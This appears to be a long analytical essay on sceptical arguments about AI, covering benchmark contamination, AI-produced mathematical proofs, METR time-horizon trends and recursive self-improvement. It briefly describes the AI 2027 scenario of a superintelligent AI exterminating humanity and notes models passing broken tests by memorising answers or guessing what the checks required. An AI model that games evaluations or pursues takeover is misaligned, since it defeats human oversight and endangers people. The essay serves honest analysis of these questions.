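Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a test of programming. Its makers collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source software projects and programmers had since resolved. The model receives the user's report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to repair the code. Its work has to pass two sets of tests that it can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of new model announcements.

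In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. The most common flaw was that the tests rejected correct repairs. In one case the tests would run only if the repair included a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description.

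The 59.4 per cent applies only to 138 problems that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, so they aren't a fair sample of the benchmark. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16 per cent of the full 500. Most of the flaws make scores too low, because a programmer who did everything right could still fail.

Contamination makes scores too high, and OpenAI found a lot of it. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem, and each reproduced some of the original repairs or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's reference number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of these, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly identified the later version of the software that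 had introduced it.

If all 31 of GPT-5.2's solutions came from memory, they added about six percentage points to its score, and memory may also have helped with fairer problems. Six points are a small part of a score near 80, but they matter a great deal when comparing models, because the best published score had risen by only that much in six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test designed to resist contamination, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release. They accept that harder tasks explain some of the gap. But the figure was well out of date when they used it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30 per cent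 of the tasks were broken, and stopped recommending it. If every broken task rejected correct repairs, a programmer who submitted only correct repairs could hardly score above 70 per cent. So the models presumably passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests missed incomplete repairs, or because the models guessed what the tests required.

According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, academics tend to think public benchmarks are good enough for tracking research, while people making product or policy decisions often find them inadequate. Both views seem right about SWE-bench. The models improved, but nobody could tell from the scores how much of a programmer's job they could do.

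Landgrebe and Smith say it would be a mistake to treat bad benchmarks as proof of their own thesis, because a flawed test can show neither that an ability is present nor that it is absent. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

### The Apple puzzles

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on unfamiliar sequences. They expect better tests to confirm this, using material that researchers keep out of the training data and continually renew. They say that a 2025 paper from Apple already makes this obvious.

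In that paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that point, they wrote less working, although they had room for more. Even giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle barely helped.

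Critics replied that the models were failing for other reasons. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the longest lists of moves would not fit within the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write one. Some of Apple's puzzles about getting people across a river in a small boat had no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

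In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the tests. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight discs. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

Apple's researchers had therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which lost their place in long, repetitive procedures. But this is odd evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science and its solution is in many textbooks and web pages. The models had the solution in their training data but failed because carrying it out took many steps without a mistake. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand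 moves, and would sensibly write a program instead.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A better test of the prediction uses problems no one has solved, so the answers can't have leaked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects unsolved problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. No one had found such a grid when Epoch AI set the problem, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics by themselves by July 2026.

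Far larger results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these problems as completely solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on a commercial service. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in the proof-checking language Lean for 42 per cent of the results. It withdrew three of the other proofs within days and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

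One of these results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any number x. The size of its error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers where the function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. If it is true, the error is never much larger than √x, and no much smaller bound is possible.

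Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width beside that line. OpenAI's system proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. If we ignore some smaller factors, the estimate of that number could be off by about 100 trillion under the October result, but by only about 100 million if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

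On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suspects that this is more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

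A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been proved never to accept a false result, provided that the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Mathematicians already trusted these axioms, and Gödel's second theorem would lead us to expect that some axioms must always be trusted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check and found no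 errors. He also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's work. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude". He guided the approach, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows what an excellent mathematician and a machine could do together, while the less famous October results are better evidence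 of what a machine can do with little help.

In the blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. People contributed to some of these results, as Alpöge did, but nobody has suggested that mathematicians improved enough without AI to explain the increase.

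Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure, 21 per cent, for the October papers. These figures don't support the idea that AI systems are mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight.

### Are these results new, or rearranged?

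Contamination in the ordinary sense can't explain a proof that nobody had written down, but the proof's ingredients can be in the training data, and usually were. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had used the technique in earlier papers and described the machine's use of it as deeply creative. A number theorist quoted in *Quanta* said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

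Most human mathematics also recombines existing techniques, and Sauer says that mathematicians are known for applying the same few tricks again and again. If a new combination solves a problem that had defeated everyone who knew those techniques, it is hard to see why a sceptic should discount it as only recombination.

Landgrebe and Smith could more plausibly say of mathematics what they said of Go, that it is a closed world with fixed rules. A program can also check whether a proof is right, so engineers can let a model attempt millions of problems and automatically reward it for correct solutions. Nobody can do this for comforting a patient or negotiating a treaty. Mathematics may therefore be close to the best case for machines, and we shouldn't assume that they are as good at everything else. This is a fair point, but in making it Landgrebe and Smith would give up the prediction about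 sequences absent from the training data. They could still claim that machines can't cope where the rules are unknown or keep changing.

OpenAI's system tried about 4,000 open problems in October and had something to publish on about 9 per cent of them. No mathematician could match that, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

### Unknown rules and paying customers

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a machine can work out unfamiliar rules, using simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, has a few possible moves, and must find out by trial what the moves do and what the goal is. Each game has its own rules. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so a machine can't do well by trying everything. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game, and the leading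 AI systems scored under 1 per cent.

In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The setup is the software that connects the model to the game, and it can greatly affect the score, for example by controlling how much the model remembers of what it has already tried. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. But the 100 per cent is also evidence of what machines can do, since a machine includes its software, as long as the adapted software contained no hints about the games.

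Goodhart's law probably explains part of the rise. ARC-AGI tests are famous, some of the games are public, and developers had a strong incentive to train their models on similar ones. But such practice doesn't reveal the rules of a new game, and a person who had played a hundred puzzle games would also be quicker at the next one. The more serious limitation is that the rules, once discovered, stay the same, so a machine that quickly learns the hidden rules of a small environment may still fail in a large one that keeps changing.

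Paid work is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, such as animations, architectural plans and computer games. An agent is a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself. It receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects on which it passes.

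In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Many of the failures were crude, such as damaged files, videos that stopped too early, and drawings of a house that did not match from one angle to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of the best earlier models in its table.

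A leak probably doesn't explain this, because most of the projects are private and a person has to judge the result. Still, the model fell short on nearly six projects in ten. It's unclear how far behind people that puts it, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first either. If the judges rarely called a tie, two equally good professionals would each pass only about half the time. But the index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can work well with colleagues or handle a client who changes their mind halfway through.

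### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for weaknesses in AI models by writing *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the question, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent.

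This fall shows that the model's errors vary from one try to the next. If it lacked the knowledge to answer 3 per cent of the questions, it would get the same ones wrong every time, and asking again would make no difference. A model with a random 3 per cent chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). It would complete 50 such steps without a mistake about 22 per cent of the time. An agent can check its own work and correct some errors, and in mathematics Lean catches all of them. But in a job where nobody notices a mistake until later, a machine that does very well on average may be worse than a consistent person.

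Landgrebe and Smith make a similar complaint about software, blaming AI-written code for high error rates and for outages at Amazon in March 2026. Although they deny that machines can ever be intelligent, they concede that language models are very effective for programming when people carefully review the output.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text questions, presumably because more reasoning doesn't help if a model has misread the picture. Moravec made a similar observation in the 1980s, when he wrote that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

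There is no comparable evidence of success for physical work. Mathematics, puzzle games and freelance design all happen on a computer, where a failed attempt does little harm and the machine can start again. These results don't show that a machine could rewire an old house. That job takes thought as well as hands, because every house is different and the electrician has to work out what earlier owners did.

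### Which sceptical claims survive

The 2026 proofs refute the claim that machines can only repeat what people already know. They also refute Landgrebe and Smith's prediction as they worded it.

These results don't affect the Gödel argument, which allows machines to prove any number of new theorems. They don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's general thesis either, because no machine yet copes with the whole of human life about as well as people do. But Landgrebe and Smith have lost their best argument for dismissing the evidence, and their thesis now depends on a sharp difference between closed and open worlds. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the two differ only in degree.

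Claims of practical impossibility are weaker than they were. Machines trained on human culture are now ahead of us in parts of mathematics, although Humphrys thought they would need a culture of their own. These results do not affect van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because none of these tests requires a machine to behave like a person.

LeCun's doubts about language models are now harder to defend for work with symbols. They are more plausible for vision and physical work, where the models are weakest and he thinks a world model is most needed. Brooks's estimate of "well over 100 years" now looks much too long for most intellectual tasks, although he also required consciousness, which no benchmark measures.

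The Remote Labor Index neither strengthens nor weakens Kelly's claim that smarter machines won't replace us, because its judges can assess whether a client would have accepted a machine's work but not whether clients will stop hiring people.

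## Whether intelligence can rise far above the human level

A machine that satisfied every client on the Remote Labor Index would match professional freelancers, which is far short of superintelligence. Many people who expect machines to go much further rely on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in 1965.

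### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it will far surpass people.
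3. So it could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the passage.

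The third step is the doubtful one. A machine could be better than every engineer at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. The improvements might also shrink. Suppose we could score intelligence on a scale where the cleverest people get 100 and the first ultraintelligent machine gets 120. It designs a machine that scores 130, which designs one that scores 135, and the next scores 137.5. If each gain continues to be half the one before, every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but none reaches 140. An explosion requires that the gains don't shrink like this and that the steps don't take longer and longer. Most of the sceptics' arguments are reasons to think that the gains will shrink or the steps will slow down.

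### One scale or many?

My imaginary scores put intelligence on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, who had argued at Stanford in 2000 that smarter machines wouldn't replace us, denies that such a scale exists. Kelly (2017) doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He thinks minds differ in many separate abilities and that any design has to trade one against another. A machine designed to do everything will be like a Swiss army knife, which does many things passably and none very well.

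Kelly is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but machines could still surpass us. Athletic ability has no single scale either, yet a good decathlete would beat most of us at all ten events. Trade-offs also matter less to a system with more resources. A human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, whereas an AI system can fill a warehouse. It can also contain many specialized models and pass each question to the right one, without the user needing to know which one answered.

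Kelly also argues that intelligence presumably has a limit, since temperature, space and speed are all finite, and he asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't the human level. It would be a remarkable coincidence if it were, given the tight resource constraints under which human intelligence evolved. A limit could also be far above us, just as the speed of light is finite but about 200 million times walking speed. Good's argument requires that intelligence can exceed ours, but not that it can increase without limit.

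Go provides some evidence that machines' progress doesn't naturally stop at the human level. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and after three days of playing against itself it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, points out that Go programs improved this fast without redesigning themselves. So machines might far surpass us in some fields even if Good's intelligence explosion never happens.

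Kelly makes a stronger case when he asks for evidence that machine intelligence grows exponentially. In 2017 he could find exponential growth only in the resources that people put into AI. He asked Ray Kurzweil, one of the field's best-known optimists, who replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms, so levels arrive one at a time at a steady pace. As Kelly noticed, that is nearly the opposite of an explosion. Kelly also says that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of runaway is greater than zero. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, an unconvinced response from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, said that a runaway wasn't imminent but that machines would almost certainly surpass us eventually.

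### Surroundings and bottlenecks

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, made a different case in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a whole culture. In his view, most of what we call human intelligence is outside our heads, in civilisation, and our surroundings rather than our brains currently hold us back, so a better brain by itself would achieve little.

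This is clearly true in part. A person with Isaac Newton's brain, born 20,000 years earlier, would not have invented calculus. But a language model doesn't have that disadvantage, because its engineers train it on a large part of what our culture has written down. Brains must matter a good deal too, because a chimpanzee raised among people and books doesn't learn to read. Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion see intelligence as a superpower, with an almost supernatural capacity to shape the world. MIRI replied that this was "A good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee."

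Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but he expects it to be undramatic, because when engineers speed up one part of a system, another part starts to hold it back. For example, a research project might take ten weeks, with eight spent on thinking and programming and two on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI made the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project would take 2.8 weeks. Even if AI made them instantaneous, the project would still take two weeks, so AI could finish only five times as many projects unless it also found a way to run fewer or shorter experiments.

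### Knowledge, experiments and power

Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks research gets harder as we learn more. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, recalled a time when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, and said in 1975 that first-rate physicists now found it hard to do even second-rate work.

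Mukunda also thinks that intelligence is limited by the feedback it gets. AI has done best at mathematics, programming and weather forecasting, where data is plentiful and errors can be found quickly. In cancer research, data is scarcer and errors take longer to find, because patients take years to respond to a treatment. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone is enough "thinkism". He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that no one can speed up a cell's metabolism.

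These are good arguments against instant cures, but they leave room for much faster progress than we are used to. Mukunda allows that intelligence might raise the share of tested drugs that work. Suppose that share is now one in ten, and a better scientist could choose drugs well enough to raise it to one in two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same number of trials would yield five times as many useful drugs.

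Mukunda says an advantage in thinking can't build a power grid or a supply chain overnight. The laboratory at Los Alamos, with some of the best physicists alive, accounted for about 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while plants to make uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. The need for infrastructure limits how many machines companies can run, but it is less clear that it limits how good each one can be. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains, so machines could presumably get much more thought out of the same electricity.

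Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a similar argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He said that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an elixir that can solve any problem, but that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which takes more than running an algorithm faster. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he attacks *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then exterminates humanity. If Pinker's account of knowledge is right, three months is hard to believe. The AI would have to design new kinds of factory, find the flaws in the designs and get materials to the icecaps, all of which take time however intelligent the AI is. But this objection does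 not rule out a slower version of the scenario.

### A toy model

All these sceptics think improvement gets harder as it goes on. Someone who agrees with Good can accept that, because the machines doing the research would also be getting better. The outcome depends on whether the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty, and a toy model helps show how much.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to improve AI, and that the research effort doubles each time their capability doubles. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs *w* times as much work as the one before. The time a doubling takes is the work divided by the effort, so each one takes *w*/2 times as long as the last.

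If *w* is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the whole endless series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. If *w* is 3, each takes half as long again. Ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand, come at very different times:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
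| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.75 | Just under 4 years |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27 | About 113 years |

Sceptics have to show that the work more than doubles, not just that progress gets harder, because it gets harder in every row of this table. In Mukunda's example of computer chips, density has doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times since the early 1970s. If we spread an 18-fold increase in researchers over 20 doublings, each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last, so *w* was about 1.15. There was no explosion in chip design because doubling a chip's density doesn't double the number of chip designers, but something like that doubling might happen when AI does AI research.

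Capability can't become infinite after 48 months. At some point the work needed for each doubling must start to increase faster, as programs approach the best that the available chips can do. Suppose *w* is 1.5 for the first four doublings and 3 after that. The first four take about 33 months and make the machines 16 times as capable. The fifth takes nearly eight months and the sixth more than eleven. The explosion is over once doublings start taking longer, but by then people might be a long way behind.

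Research takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments use computing power, which can limit progress. Suppose the two are equally important, so that effort is proportional to the square root of labour × computing power, and suppose the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling the AI labour then raises the effort by only 41 per cent. With *w* at 1.5, each doubling now takes about 6 per cent longer than the last, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding. The dispute therefore depends on two numbers, how fast the work increases and how much extra labour helps, and nobody knows either very well.

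### The length of tasks that machines can do

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurement of the trend. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to find each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of GPT-4 is between three and four minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed at about half of the tasks of that length, so it could not do every five-hour job or be relied on for one.

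The horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. From 2024 onwards it doubled every 89 days, which would multiply it by 17 in a year. A shrinking doubling time looks like the fast case in the toy model, but companies were spending more and more on computing power throughout, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI helping with research. The 89-day figure also depends on the choice of tasks, and METR's previous set gave 109 days.

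An hour of human time isn't a fixed unit of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress look too fast while models were in the easier range. It also makes the later progress more impressive, because time horizons kept doubling at about the same rate after models had passed that range.

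The measurements are now least reliable for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

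In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the rapid growth continued on tasks that a program can mark. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. These results matter for Good's argument because deciding what to work on next is a large part of research, and no program can mark it.

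Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks the whole trend misleads people about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Naam estimates that, for an 80 per cent success rate, METR-style extrapolation gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

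The gap is probably too large to be due entirely to a difference in ability. Real requests are often vague, and some are impossible. If nobody could carry out one short request in five, even a perfect machine would have an 80 per cent horizon close to zero. Naam considers this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. Even so, his comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work.

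### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Good's argument is about why models improve, which task lengths do not show. In the autumn of 2026 METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating the cause, with access that outsiders rarely get. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

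The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis. It also covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Readers also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

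Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that for progress to have doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than two times. In a simple version of the arithmetic, better software and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, software progress has to triple for total progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, as in the square-root formula above, tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the speed-up was four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. She thinks it may be about ten by now, since the easy ideas have gone, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

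If this is right, AI labour is growing extremely fast. But a sceptic can point out that, by the same calculation, ten times the labour produced only twice the progress, which is what one would expect if Chollet is right about bottlenecks.

We also can't tell from one faster year which row of the toy model we are in. When AI first becomes useful for research, effort jumps and progress speeds up, whatever the value of *w*. To tell the cases apart, we would need to see whether the following doublings take more time or less. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks the loop into stages and asks what METR's finding implies about each. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about how far extra labour can go without more computing power. METR saw no sign of serious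 bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought, but that "It could still go either way." Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are bolder in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They expect AI researchers that outdo the best human teams to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress.

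Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

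These two statements may not conflict. In the middle row of the toy model, AI does a rapidly growing amount of research, but the pace stays constant because each step needs correspondingly more work. Without AI, progress would have slowed. So the October report and Kavukcuoglu could both be right: there was no acceleration, and AI was doing a lot of the work. Things may also have changed in a few weeks, or an executive may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than his researchers were in a technical report. Either way, steady progress at one company is evidence against a general acceleration, but it is little evidence about whether self-improvement is happening. The phrase "a major factor", without a figure, isn't evidence of how strong the loop is.

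### Sceptics about speed

The philosopher Dan Williams calls himself a "responsible" sceptic. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a set of views common among people who work on AI safety. They hold that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will soon produce systems far more capable than anyone at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams accepts the direction of these claims but doubts their speed and scale. He expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and the effects on the world to be more gradual.

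He calls this scepticism responsible because it accepts what machines can already do and doesn't assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could copy. That sets him apart from Penrose and from Landgrebe and Smith. He counts Pinker as a sceptic of the same kind as himself. He admits he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so people who share it have to allow that the believers may be right.

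One of his reasons is that crazy things rarely happen, and the largest and fastest transformation in history would be very crazy. I think this is a good reason to doubt any forecast that puts the transformation in 2027. It is a weaker reason to doubt that machines will keep getting more capable, because that requires no sudden break with the past. Even in the slow row of the toy model, where each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, four doublings take about eight years and make machines 16 times as capable.

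## Whether machines that surpass people would replace them

Even if sceptics such as Williams are right about the speed of progress, machines may still surpass us eventually. But greater ability wouldn't automatically give them control. Parents are far more capable than their baby, yet the baby's needs often determine when they get up.

### Work, power and existence

Machines could replace people in their work, in power or in existence. They have replaced people in a job when nobody finds it worth paying a person to do it, which can happen in one job without affecting others. They have replaced people in power when people no longer decide what happens, even if officials still sign whatever the machines recommend.

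People can lose their work and still keep their power. Pensioners don't have jobs, but they vote, own houses and shares, and have a lot of influence on governments. People could also lose their power and still live long, comfortable lives, as Butler expected.

If a few people owned all the capable machines, they might use them to rule everyone else. That would be terrible for most people, but machines would not have replaced humanity in power, because the rulers would still be human. If the owners relied on the machines' advice for everything, though, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether people or machines were in charge.

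### From greater intelligence to greater power

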